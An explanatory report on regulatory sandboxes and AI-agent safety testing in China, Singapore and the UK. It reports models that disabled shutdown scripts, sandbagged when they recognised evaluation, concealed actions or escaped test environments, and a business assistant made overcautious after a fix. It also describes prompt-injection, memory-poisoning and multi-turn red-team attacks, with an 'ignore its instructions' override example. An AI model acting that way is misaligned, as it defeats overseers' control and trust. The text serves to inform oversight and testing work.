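# Regulatory sandboxes and safety evaluation platforms for AI agents

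## What are regulatory sandboxes and evaluation platforms, and what is different about AI agents?

Governments use regulatory sandboxes and evaluation platforms to help firms test new technology. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises the trial of a product for a limited time. An evaluation platform runs technical tests on a product and reports the results. Governments increasingly open both to AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on other software, and some also fund their development. Beijing, for example, will extend its service vouchers for small firms to new agent products under ten measures from 2026, and plans test ranges that offer security checks and mock attacks as a shared service, as 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) reported in *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026).

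### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human direction. Official definitions vary. Chinese government guidelines, as summarised on the State Council's website in May 2026, define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on a definition and lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal. IMDA treats memory, which the Chinese definition includes, as something developers sometimes add.

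Most current agents are built around a large language model, which works out the next step. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools let the agent act, for example by searching the web, writing to a database or making a payment. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and what it may do with each, such as whether it may only read a customer file or also change it. IMDA calls the resulting range of possible actions the "action-space" and distinguishes it from autonomy, which is how freely the agent can choose its own steps. The action-space is widest for "computer use" agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser, so they can click and type wherever a person could.

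One of IMDA's case studies shows how an agent's risk depends on its permissions. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, replaced its own IT help-desk system with an agent. Dayos first graded every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent now handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. If Dayos removed those limits, the model would be just as capable and well-behaved, but a wrong step could take down a live system.

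An agent's risks also depend on whose text it reads. An agent that reads only internal documents sees text written by colleagues, but access to the web or an inbox also exposes it to text from strangers. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads contains instructions that the agent then follows. For example, if an agent summarising a supplier's web page can also open a customer list and send email, instructions planted in the page could lead it to mail the list to the attacker. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents as much company information as possible. IMDA reports that when the company built an agent to chat with outsiders, it restricted that agent to a specially selected dataset and had employees vet incoming messages.

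Not every agent has such limits. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, launched with few security controls. Shenzhen's Longgang district and other Chinese local governments have drafted subsidies around it, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cities race to build AI agent hubs around OpenClaw* (2026). IMDA advises organisations to run several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access.

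### One word for several things

Engineers and regulators use "sandbox" to mean different things. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which an authority supervises the trial of a product for a limited time, with or without relief from some rules. The product may run on ordinary computers and serve real customers.

Engineers use "sandbox" to mean an isolated test environment in which an agent can act without reaching real systems. If the agent deletes a database there, it deletes a copy. A developer can set up a sandbox without permission, and doing so does not change the developer's legal position.

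An evaluation platform is a service that runs safety and security tests on AI systems and reports the results, using shared infrastructure that is often publicly funded. Much of the testing can take place in isolated environments, but a firm using the platform mainly gets the testers' skill and a report.

Official names don't reliably show whether a programme is a regulatory sandbox or an evaluation platform. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, for example, is mostly an evaluation service. Specialist testers examine applications for problems such as data leakage, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*. The distinction matters because a product can complete a regulatory sandbox without anyone having systematically attacked it, and an agent with excellent test results can still be illegal to sell.

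### From British finance to AI

The regulatory sandbox comes from financial regulation. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed it to the Treasury in *Regulatory sandbox* (November 2015) and took the first applications in June 2016. The aim was to let firms try products on real customers "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Start-ups faced the cost of full authorisation before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. Established firms already had authorisation and worried more that the FCA might later take action against them over a new product.

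The FCA offered four tools for these problems. A restricted authorisation lets a start-up carry out only its test. Individual guidance explains how existing rules apply to a firm's test. In a "no enforcement action" letter, the FCA promises not to pursue the firm over agreed test activities. A rule waiver is a regulator's time-limited promise not to apply or enforce a named rule against a sandbox participant. The FCA used restricted authorisation most often, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), although debates about sandboxes focus mostly on rule waivers. The FCA could not waive requirements that came from EU law, and firms with no-enforcement letters remained fully liable to their customers.

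One example in the 2015 proposal reads like an early plan for testing an agent. A firm would offer software that gives automated investment advice to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would check the advice before any transaction went through. IMDA now recommends much the same for agents, with few users and a human check before steps that are hard to reverse. The proposal also included a "virtual sandbox", which the FCA wanted industry to build. This was a simulated environment in which firms could try products on public or shared data without entering the market. The founding document therefore used "sandbox" in both its legal and technical senses, which may be part of why people still confuse the two.

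The model has since spread to other sectors, including health care, and then to AI. *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), by the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank, has the most recent global count. It lists 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, including 17 in the United States and 11 in the United Kingdom. It classes 49 as regulatory, 23 as operational (they supply data, software or infrastructure for testing) and 18 as hybrids.

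Most of the apparent growth in AI sandboxes since January 2025 must come from wider counting. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) counted 31 national sandboxes designed specifically for AI as of that month, about a third of the total in the newer dataset a year and a half later. But according to the launch dates in the newer dataset, 69 of its 90 sandboxes had started by the end of 2024, so only 21 are new. The total now includes local and multi-country schemes, and programmes in which AI is one technology among several, such as Japan's, which also covers blockchain and robotics. The earliest entry is a computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2015 and does not call an AI sandbox. The count probably misses some sandboxes as well. The Datasphere Initiative concedes that operational schemes tend to be less well documented, and its map shows only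 one AI sandbox in mainland China and two in Hong Kong.

### The course of a trial

Most regulatory sandboxes follow the FCA's sequence fairly closely. A firm applies and explains why it needs the sandbox. The FCA asks whether the product is new, whether consumers could benefit, and whether the firm has researched the rules and risks. Selection can be strict. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applicants in the first two rounds, and 41 of those reached testing.

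The firm and the regulator then agree on a test plan that sets the scale of the trial, what the firm will measure, how often it will report, and how customers will be protected. Depending on the product, the protection might be informed consent, guaranteed compensation or extra capital. An agent's test plan would also need to specify the model version, tools and permissions, because changing any of them changes the system being tested.

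The supervised trial comes next. In the FCA's scheme, it lasts up to six months, and each firm has a case officer. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of AI sandboxes in five jurisdictions, reports that trials across sandboxes generally range from three months to two years, usually with four to twenty organisations in a group. Every FCA participant must also have an exit plan so that it can end the test at any point with little harm to customers. One early participant used its plan because too few consumers had signed up.

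After the trial, the firm writes a final report, the FCA reviews it, and the firm decides whether to launch. A start-up with a restricted authorisation must still apply to have the restrictions lifted. Publication is the least certain stage. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that supervisors often compile the lessons of a round but some share them only within government, in which case customers and competitors learn little beyond the fact that a trial took place.

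### Advice, test facilities and waivers

Schemes differ widely in what they offer participants. Some give advice. For example, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, worked with the public employment service France Travail on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. The CNIL recommended standard prompts that steer users away from entering personal data, and filters for sensitive terms. France Travail gained a better understanding of how existing law applied to its tool.

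Other schemes, such as Singapore's, supply test facilities, and participants receive findings about their systems. A third group waives rules. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a firm up to two years of "regulatory mitigation", which may include exemptions from state law, a cap on fines, or time to correct a breach before any penalty. A Utah agreement offers no protection against federal law or other states' laws, such as California's. Some schemes combine these offers. For example, the FCA's original programme had both guidance and waivers.

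Experts disagree on whether a scheme that only gives advice counts as a regulatory sandbox. The OECD's 2023 paper *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* includes a waiver from specific legal provisions in its description, which would exclude purely advisory schemes. The OECD has since acknowledged that no definition is universally accepted, and in practice the term is now used broadly enough to include them. As a result, "our agent went through a government sandbox" conveys very little by itself. Test results provide limited evidence of how a firm's agent behaves, but legal advice and waivers, though useful to the firm, provide none.

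### Why "tested before release" means less for an agent

The instruments are used at different stages of a product's life. Developers use isolated test environments from the first prototype onwards and can return to them for every later change. Evaluation platforms become useful once there is a working system, typically in the run-up to release. Regulatory sandboxes are used around the time of release, since a trial with real users needs a product that more or less works. Once the product is in daily use, the remaining checks are mostly the firms' own logging and monitoring.

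Tests further along this line are more realistic but less contained, so no setting offers both full realism and full safety. IMDA advises organisations to test agents in conditions as close as possible to real use, but in the same passage warns against giving agents access too early to tools that affect the real world.

For many products, such as kettles, this sequence works well enough because people use the same product that was tested. An agent can change after release. The developer may update the model, and the organisation using the agent may connect it to another database or remove an approval step that staff found tedious. Even if nobody changes the agent, the websites and emails it reads differ every day, and one may contain an injected instruction that no tester tried. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations, before counting model versions or levels of permission, and nobody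 tests them all. A language model can also respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once is limited evidence even for the configuration tested. This is why IMDA recommends running each test many times.

Phones and cars also receive software updates, so AI agents differ only in degree, but the difference is large. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, released two coding agents to its own staff in October 2025 after extensive testing. It barred them from critical systems and from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. By May 2026 it had added a third agent, Claude Code, and was starting to extend access to other agencies and to allow connections to approved outside tools. Within about seven months, the products, users and permissions had all changed since GovTech's first tests. GovTech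 had planned for these changes and tested its new safeguards with simulated attacks as it introduced them.

IMDA therefore treats testing before release as a baseline. It suggests that organisations decide in advance which changes will trigger a new review and how thorough that review should be, with a light check for a reworded prompt and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. But the framework is guidance, and an organisation that skips the new review can still truthfully say that it tested its agent before release.

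## How does China combine subsidies for AI agents with safety testing?

China has mostly subsidised AI agents before setting up public facilities to test them. On 7 March 2026, Shenzhen's Longgang district published ten draft measures to support OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and other districts followed within days. In the same weeks, the central industry ministry and the national computer emergency response team, which handles cyberattacks and software flaws, issued warnings about the software these districts were preparing to subsidise.

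A district can reasonably want start-ups to build on OpenClaw while a ministry explains the dangers of installing it carelessly. But users can ignore a warning, whereas a district that pays developers can withhold the money until they fix a flaw. Longgang's measures were only a draft for comment, so they did not entitle any company to payment.

A major standards body has since published a 90-page report on agent safety that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the newsletter AI Safety in China interprets the report as a shift from ad hoc warnings about agents like OpenClaw towards more systematic governance.

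Local governments have to meet a national target of 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027 (City News Service, *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*). Jiangsu province has set the same percentage for smart devices and agents, according to the columnist Kuaidao Qingyi's *北京专门为智能体开发布会* (2026). In July, Shanghai announced subsidies of up to tens of millions of yuan for AI in manufacturing, including industrial agents. Adoption is easier to measure than safety, which gives officials a reason to start with subsidies.

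### Beijing's ten measures

Beijing's policy goes further than Longgang's draft because it is in force and includes plans for safety testing. The city presented it on 23 July 2026 as document 京发改〔2026〕1185号. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) gives the official English title as *Several Measures of Beijing Municipality on Accelerating AI Agent-Driven Development*. Kuaidao Qingyi reviewed the policy item by item and found no earlier provincial document that covered the technology, applications, business models and governance of agents together.

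| Item | What the city plans |
|---|---|
| 1 | Better base models, able to plan and to finish very long tasks |
| 2 | "Harness engineering": the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and cooperation with other agents |
| 3 | Engineers from AI firms who work inside client companies and rebuild their processes around agents |
| 4 | Agents in phones, glasses, cars and robots, with purchase subsidies for qualifying products |
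| 5 | Support for one-person companies and other very small firms that rely on AI |
| 6 | New ways to charge for AI, by the value of the result instead of the amount of text processed |
| 7 | Graded supervision, shared security services, action against abuse, and faster legislation |
| 8 | Computing power, data, finance and staff; some districts may try out vouchers for agent services |
| 9 | Open-source development and help for firms that sell abroad |
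| 10 | A list of funded projects, which the Development and Reform Commission coordinates |

The largest subsidy, in Beijing, is up to 100 million yuan for a selected project, according to Zhang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *北京推出10条举措加快智能体引领发展* (2026). The city will keep a rolling list of projects in basic technology, shared platforms and demonstration applications, according to *新政加持！北京智能体发展跑出“加速度”* (2026) by Beijing Fabu, the city government's news account. It will choose them through open competitions, in which it publishes a problem and teams bid to solve it, and "horse races", in which several teams work on the same problem at once. The announcement doesn't make a security test a condition of funding. A shared testing facility could presumably qualify as a shared platform, but the announcement doesn't mention one.

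Beijing also offers smaller support of up to 30 million yuan towards computing equipment, software upgrades and first uses of a model, according to 科技日报. Even the 100 million yuan ceiling is about a thousandth of the 95 billion yuan that the city's AI firms raised in the first half of 2026. If Beijing attached safety conditions to its grants, they would probably influence small firms much more than the largest developers, which can do without the money.

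#### Item 7

Item 7, which covers safety, is worded more firmly on some measures than on others. Kuaidao Qingyi points out that Beijing will "explore" graded supervision, meaning stricter treatment for riskier agents, but will make action against malicious use routine and "accelerate" legislation. Beijing has not yet set the grades, so a developer can't look up which grade its product falls into or what that grade entails.

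The city also wants to expand four shared security services for agents: vulnerability scanning, safety testing, attack-and-defence exercises and certification. A vulnerability scan searches an agent's code and plug-ins for known flaws, but it would not show whether the agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email. Testers find that out by attacking the agent, which they can do safely in a test range, a mock network with invented mailboxes, websites and databases. Small firms rarely have the staff to build one, which is a good argument for a shared range. Certification gives buyers a mark based on test results. The mark's value depends on the tests and the body that issues it, but neither the July announcement nor the October report in 科技日报 names a certifier or a pass standard.

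Beijing will also support the development of large models that specialise in security, under the slogan 以模治模, roughly "govern models with models". Such a model could write thousands of attacks for a test range, or read the log of an agent's actions and flag suspicious ones. Some automation of this kind is hard to avoid, because no human team could read every log of a popular agent. But the security model is also a language model, so text that an attacker plants to mislead the agent can end up in the log and mislead the security model too.

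All of this was still a plan in October, when Lin Jianhua, deputy head of the Beijing Development and Reform Commission, said the city would speed up work on security infrastructure for agents and described the test ranges as something to build.

Each item ends by naming the departments responsible for it. According to Kuaidao Qingyi, the first nine items all name the Development and Reform Commission, the Science and Technology Commission (with the committee that runs the Zhongguancun technology district) and the Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. The city's cyberspace office, which polices online services, appears only in item 4, on devices, and item 7, on safety. The departments that promote agents therefore share responsibility for item 7 with the office that supervises agents.

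#### What already runs in Beijing

The only regulatory sandbox in Beijing that 科技日报 mentions is for data. It belongs to an AI data training base in the city's south-eastern development zone and is meant to open up the flow of data from industries such as health care and aerospace. Neither the July announcement nor the October report mentions a regulatory sandbox for agents. Kuaidao Qingyi lists four things to look for before believing that the policy has taken effect. One of them is permissions and sandboxes that can "really" stop an agent when something goes wrong.

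Beijing has places where developers can try out agents. Haidian, the university district, is opening city management and public services to AI trials, and a district official spoke of creating a "super AI testing ground". The city is also supporting nearly ten national pilot bases for AI applications and encouraging its districts to build platforms that verify applications at city scale. But officials present these projects mainly as ways to make agents more useful. Lin argues that data from real use will flow back to developers and improve the product. Such trials could also produce safety evidence if developers had to record failures and an authority read the records.

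The safety controls already in force in Beijing are older and mostly cover models and content. By October developers had filed 259 large models with the authorities and registered another 195 AI products. The filings include phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao (ByteDance's AI brand), so the system already covers products that can act on a user's phone. Providers must also label AI-generated content, both visibly and in hidden data. In a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI applications, Beijing acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and removed 92,800 pieces of content. The city can enforce rules on AI services, but it has much less experience of judging whether an agent will make mistakes such as deleting the wrong files.

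### The national policy of May 2026

Beijing's plan for graded supervision follows a national policy, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents, which three central bodies issued on 8 May 2026. They are the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online services, the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (Tang, 2026, *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*). According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this is the first document in which China systematically treats agents as a subject of governance in their own right. Earlier rules dealt mainly with generative AI, model filing, content and data.

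The Opinions are meant to promote agents as well as control them. Their opening paragraph, in the translation edited by Sinocism, presents them as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" programme, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Industrial security matters too. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the Opinions appeared just over two weeks after the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a maker of general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal.

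Supervision depends on the sector's risk. City News Service reports that agents in high-risk sectors, such as health care and public safety, will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls. Low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. In both, users are to keep the final decision and be able to see what the agent is doing.

Sorting agents by sector is simple to administer, but it can misstate the risk of individual products. An agent that only finds free meeting rooms in a hospital could do little harm, while one at an ordinary retailer might be able to change prices, issue refunds and email every customer. As Singapore's Dayos found with its help-desk agent, much of the risk comes from permissions, which vary greatly within a sector.

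Open-source agents are also harder to recall than cars or toasters. If a company runs an agent on its own servers, it can switch the agent off or restore an earlier version for everyone. But thousands of people may have installed and altered their own copies of open-source software such as OpenClaw, and no company can withdraw them all. As local governments promote open-source agents more, they can rely less on recalls to correct mistakes, so testing before installation becomes more useful.

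The Opinions set the principle that users have the final say, and more detailed guidance followed in September. How well this works in practice depends on how often an agent asks for approval. Users have no real say if it never asks, but an agent that asks before every click is of little use, and its users will soon approve everything without reading it.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

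China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drew it up with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework replaces versions from 2024 and 2025. It gives agents their own risk category and a nine-page appendix on risk management, the longest of its three.

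TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups: identity and permissions, planning, tools, and memory. An attacker may steal an agent's credentials, or its owner may have granted it more access than it needs. When planning, an agent may misunderstand what the user wants, drift from the task, or adopt a goal planted by an attacker. A plug-in may be malicious or return contaminated data. An agent's memory can be distorted, polluted or stolen.

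These groups call for different tests. A reviewer can find excessive permissions by reading a list before the agent runs. Polluted memory is much harder to find, because the damage may come long after the attack. Suppose an agent reads a forged letter in March and stores a false bank account for a supplier. It may do nothing wrong until it pays an invoice in June. A test that starts with an empty memory and lasts an afternoon would miss this.

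The recommended controls are more specific than those in press accounts of the May policy. *中国对AI代理提出单独的安全要求* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that each agent should have a unique identity and only the permissions its task requires. A person should confirm important steps, such as sending data, changing settings or deleting files, and should be able to inspect, change or stop the task. This partly answers the question about users' final say, because the agent can work freely until it reaches a step with serious consequences. A tester can check most of these controls directly, for example by telling the agent to delete a file and seeing whether it asks first, but that test doesn't show whether users will read the request.

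TC260 also concludes that some models' behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluation itself. It cites industry reports of models that edited or disabled a shutdown script so that they could continue a task. Other models recognised that they were being evaluated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better verdict. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of their isolated test environments and into real systems. A test range of the kind Beijing plans would therefore need strong isolation and some way to detect an agent that behaves well only because it is being watched.

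#### Sandboxes in the framework

The framework's first principle recommends sandbox supervision as a way to control risk while giving new technology room to make and correct mistakes. Section 4.3, about a page long in the Chinese version, is titled "Establishing a flexible, dynamic, and controllable AI regulatory sandbox mechanism" in English.

TC260 can't carry out this recommendation alone. It writes standards but doesn't supervise companies and can't exempt them from the law, so a ministry, a regulator or a local government would have to open the sandbox. The same principle also limits the tolerance for mistakes by calling for prompt action against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security or human survival. It has no rule on who pays if a trial harms a customer, whereas the FCA's scheme left firms liable.

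The Datasphere Initiative's incomplete map shows only one such sandbox in mainland China, though some officials talk as if they were already common. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the framework, said that China uses sandbox supervision and similar mechanisms to give AI innovation room for error, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Claims like Li's are hard to check because "sandbox" is as ambiguous in Chinese as in English. The framework uses the same word, 沙箱, for supervised trials in its first principle and for technical isolation in a passage on cyberattacks.

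### Which texts bind companies

Few of the texts on agents bind companies directly. Beijing's measures assign work to city departments and offer money to firms that apply. The May document has more authority because three central bodies issued it, but Chinese "opinions" are policy documents that direct ministries and local governments. Regulators generally need a law, a regulation or a mandatory standard before they can penalise a company. City News Service's headline misleadingly calls the Opinions "regulations".

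Framework 3.0 is voluntary. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. That gives it some practical force. After an accident, a company that ignored the framework's advice may struggle to explain, for example, why its agent could delete files without anyone's approval.

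A mandatory national standard, 智能体应用安全基本要求 (Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications), would change this arrangement more than any other document. It was still in preparation on 18 September 2026, according to Sputnik. Until such standards take effect, the strict tier in the May policy lacks much of its content. A general AI law may follow. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI legislation, and three groups of legal scholars have published model laws.

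For now, the binding rules for companies are mainly existing ones on filing, labelling, data and content, which apply to agents that are also generative AI services. A company can comply with all of them without anyone testing its agent against attacks.

### Who would do the testing

Li described a three-layer system in which companies assess their own products, outside specialists verify the results, and regulators check a sample. Tests should also change as the technology does, and continue throughout a product's life. This would suit agents, whose models, tools and permissions often change after release. But the system depends on having enough outside specialists and on tests they agree on.

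Those tests are incomplete, according to Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, which helped to write the framework. Wang told state television that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. Backdoors matter especially for platforms like OpenClaw, because a user who adds a stranger's plug-in gives its code some of the agent's powers.

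In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started to build a national safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing AI models. The concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These matter for agents as well, but a benchmark that examines only a model's answers would miss mistakes that agents make through their tools, such as refunding the wrong customer after describing the refund policy correctly.

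The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, is another likely tester. It has published security tests of coding models, which AI Safety in China has covered, and it both runs trustworthiness trials for agents and promotes their use. In June 2026 the Academy and the security company 360 published *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告*, a report on agents in business that covers evaluation and testing but also aims to speed up large-scale adoption, with model cases from finance, government, industry, education and medicine. A pass in the Academy's trials would be most useful to a hospital or bank choosing an agent if it came with the failures as well as the successes, and with the exact model version, tools and permissions that the testers used.

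## How do Singapore and the UK's financial regulator test agents together with firms?

Singapore and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already test agents together with firms on a small scale. Their schemes provide testers, data and advice, but the law still applies. If a participant's agent leaks customer data or pays the wrong person, the firm is as responsible as it would be outside the scheme.

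### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore's written guidance for firms is IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA revised it on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The new version adds coverage of risks that arise when several agents interact, advice on managing changes to an agent, and many of its case studies.

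IMDA's main advice is to limit an agent before deploying it. An organisation should first ask how much damage a mistake could do, as Dayos did for its help-desk agent, and how likely a mistake is. More autonomy, longer tasks and contact with outside systems all make mistakes more likely. The organisation can reduce both the likelihood and the damage by giving the agent only the tools and data its task requires, making it follow a set procedure where one exists, and preparing a way to take it offline. Like TC260, IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity. It also wants an agent to have no more authority than the person it acts for.

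IMDA prefers limits enforced by the surrounding software to limits written into the agent's instructions. An agent may ignore an instruction not to delete files, but it can't use a delete tool that it doesn't have. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, applies this to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The hardware also withholds salaries and account numbers from the agent and gives it reference codes instead. An attacker who took over the agent couldn't make it reveal an account number, because it never receives one, though the agent might still approve a false expense claim that was under the limit.

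IMDA's advice to have a person approve risky steps only works if that person reads the requests. The May version therefore suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take to decide. A reviewer who accepts every request within two seconds probably isn't reading them. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, so an organisation would need to add some deliberately bad requests to see whether reviewers catch them.

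Tencent tries to reduce how often CodeBuddy, its coding agent, asks users for approval. CodeBuddy reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. It explains complicated commands in plain language before the user approves them. It asks again if a command looks like one the user already approved but contains something suspicious.

IMDA wants organisations to test agents before deployment to see whether they finish their tasks, follow policy, recover from errors, and call the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. Testers should examine each step as well as the final result, because an agent can reach the right answer after reading a file it should not have opened.

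After deployment, the organisation should start with experienced users or low-risk systems and keep logs that nobody can delete. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should stop the agent until a person has reviewed the alert. If the approval system itself fails, the agent should be unable to act. Because people can't read every log, IMDA also suggests using other agents to monitor for anomalies, although an attacker's text could mislead them as it could mislead Beijing's security models.

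### A matching service for testers

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox gives firms practical help with testing AI agents. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched it on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It followed a pilot that paired 17 firms with 16 specialist testers between February and May. At the launch, IMDA added agents, data leakage and prompt injection to the scope, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025).

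To enter, a firm needs an application built on a large language model or a similar system. The application must be in use or being prepared for use, which rules out pure experiments. The tests must cover the whole application, since the scheme doesn't examine the underlying model separately. Each project must teach the organisers something new, for example about a type of application or an industry that earlier projects didn't cover. Testers must show that they can design technical tests and run them at scale.

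The Foundation then tries to find each firm a suitable tester. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), an overview for applicants, the tester runs every test, on its own computers or the firm's, because the scheme has no test environment. IMDA's starter kit for testing language-model applications serves as a baseline, but participants may depart from it if they explain why. The organisers don't charge for introductions or guidance, but testers may charge for their work. When the organisers published the overview, they were working on partial funding for firms.

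Only the firm and the tester see the results, unless one of them asks to share them and the organisers or another regulator agree. Regulators can observe a project unless the firm objects. In return, participants must publish some details in a standard format, including the risks they considered, their methods, the difficulties and the effort involved, but they don't have to publish the results. Nobody certifies the application at the end.

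These terms make it easy for nervous firms to join, but they also give testers a reason to be lenient, because a tester may hope to win paid work from the firm whose product it examines. On 18 May 2026 Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, through which Singapore will recognise competent outside testers. Six firms have already shown interest, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Accreditation should help buyers avoid incompetent testers, but it won't remove the incentive to be lenient if the firm still chooses and pays the tester.

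By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation. That total seems to include the pilot, because the Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases for 2025 and 13 for 2026. Few of the applications are agents. Most of the 2026 cases are chatbots or search tools, and the clearest exceptions are a management assistant, a recruitment system and an accounting system. The accounting system comes closest to an agent that acts by itself, since it continuously classifies and reconciles a company's financial records (AI Verify Foundation, *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*).

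#### A property company's assistant

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property group, built the management assistant to answer questions about its homes, offices, hotels and finances. A supervising agent checks the user's role and passes the question to another agent, which fetches the data. CDL worried most that staff would see figures they had no right to see from other parts of the business.

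Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested this with seven user accounts and four business domains. For example, a tester logged in as someone cleared only for property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. Knovel compared the replies with those authorised accounts received. It also tried ordinary attacks, such as telling the system to ignore its instructions or pretending to be a security auditor.

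The system resisted most direct attacks, but AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* describes a subtler weakness. In a new session, the system refused an indirectly worded request for restricted data. It complied with the same request when a tester asked several legitimate questions first. The attack needed both the friendly conversation and the indirect wording, so a test made up of single questions would have missed the problem.

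CDL's design was supposed to block such requests before retrieving any data. But an AI agent first had to work out which domain a question concerned, which may be why wording and context made a difference. A database that checked the user's account directly would block the request however it was phrased. IMDA prefers fixed controls of this kind.

Knovel also found errors in the answers. The system sometimes answered "unknown" when the figure was available. The Foundation also gives an example of inconsistent numbers, but it is weak because the two values for a property's average remaining lease, 0.0177 and 0.02 years, are the same number rounded differently.

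CDL then fixed the system, and Knovel tested it again. The access problem was gone and the numbers were consistent, but the system now refused to explain how it had reached its answers, something it had previously done well, because CDL had made it too cautious. The exercise took about 50 hours of CDL's time and 240 of Knovel's, including the second round. A large property group can spare that time, but a small firm would struggle to repeat the exercise after every update.

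#### A recruitment agent

The second case is Savos, a recruitment system from the Singapore company impress.ai. One part scores CVs, another interviews candidates by chat, and a third lets recruiters assess applicants against their own criteria. The chat interviewer chooses its follow-up questions without human involvement, so nobody would step in if it said something offensive or disclosed confidential information.

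The testing firm Asenion attacked the interviewer with both stored and newly generated prompts. A language model judged the replies, and people could overrule it. For each type of risk, Asenion stopped at the first successful attack and rated the risk as high. If no attack worked, it continued until it could be 95% confident that no more than 1% of attacks would succeed. That takes about 300 failed attacks in a row, assuming the attacks are independent, because a system that fails against 1% of attacks would still withstand 299 of them about 5% of the time (0.99^299). The 1% figure applies only to attacks like Asenion's, and a real attacker may invent a better one and will reuse whatever works.

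To test the CV scores, Asenion used invented CVs and compared how different groups fared. It calculated the impact ratios required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which divide one group's success rate by that of the most successful group. Asenion also built a second set of CVs to match Singapore's population, because a system that treats groups fairly in one country may not do so in another.

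The published study omits the impact ratios and the share of attacks that succeeded, so applicants can't learn from it whether Savos treated people fairly. Developers can learn more from it. Impress.ai hadn't built the product for outside testing, and the interviewer could be reached only through a login session, so the two firms had to write extra software before Asenion could test it at scale. They met weekly for four months and spent about 220 hours between them. AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* concludes that developers should make agents testable from the first day of design.

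### The trial with Google

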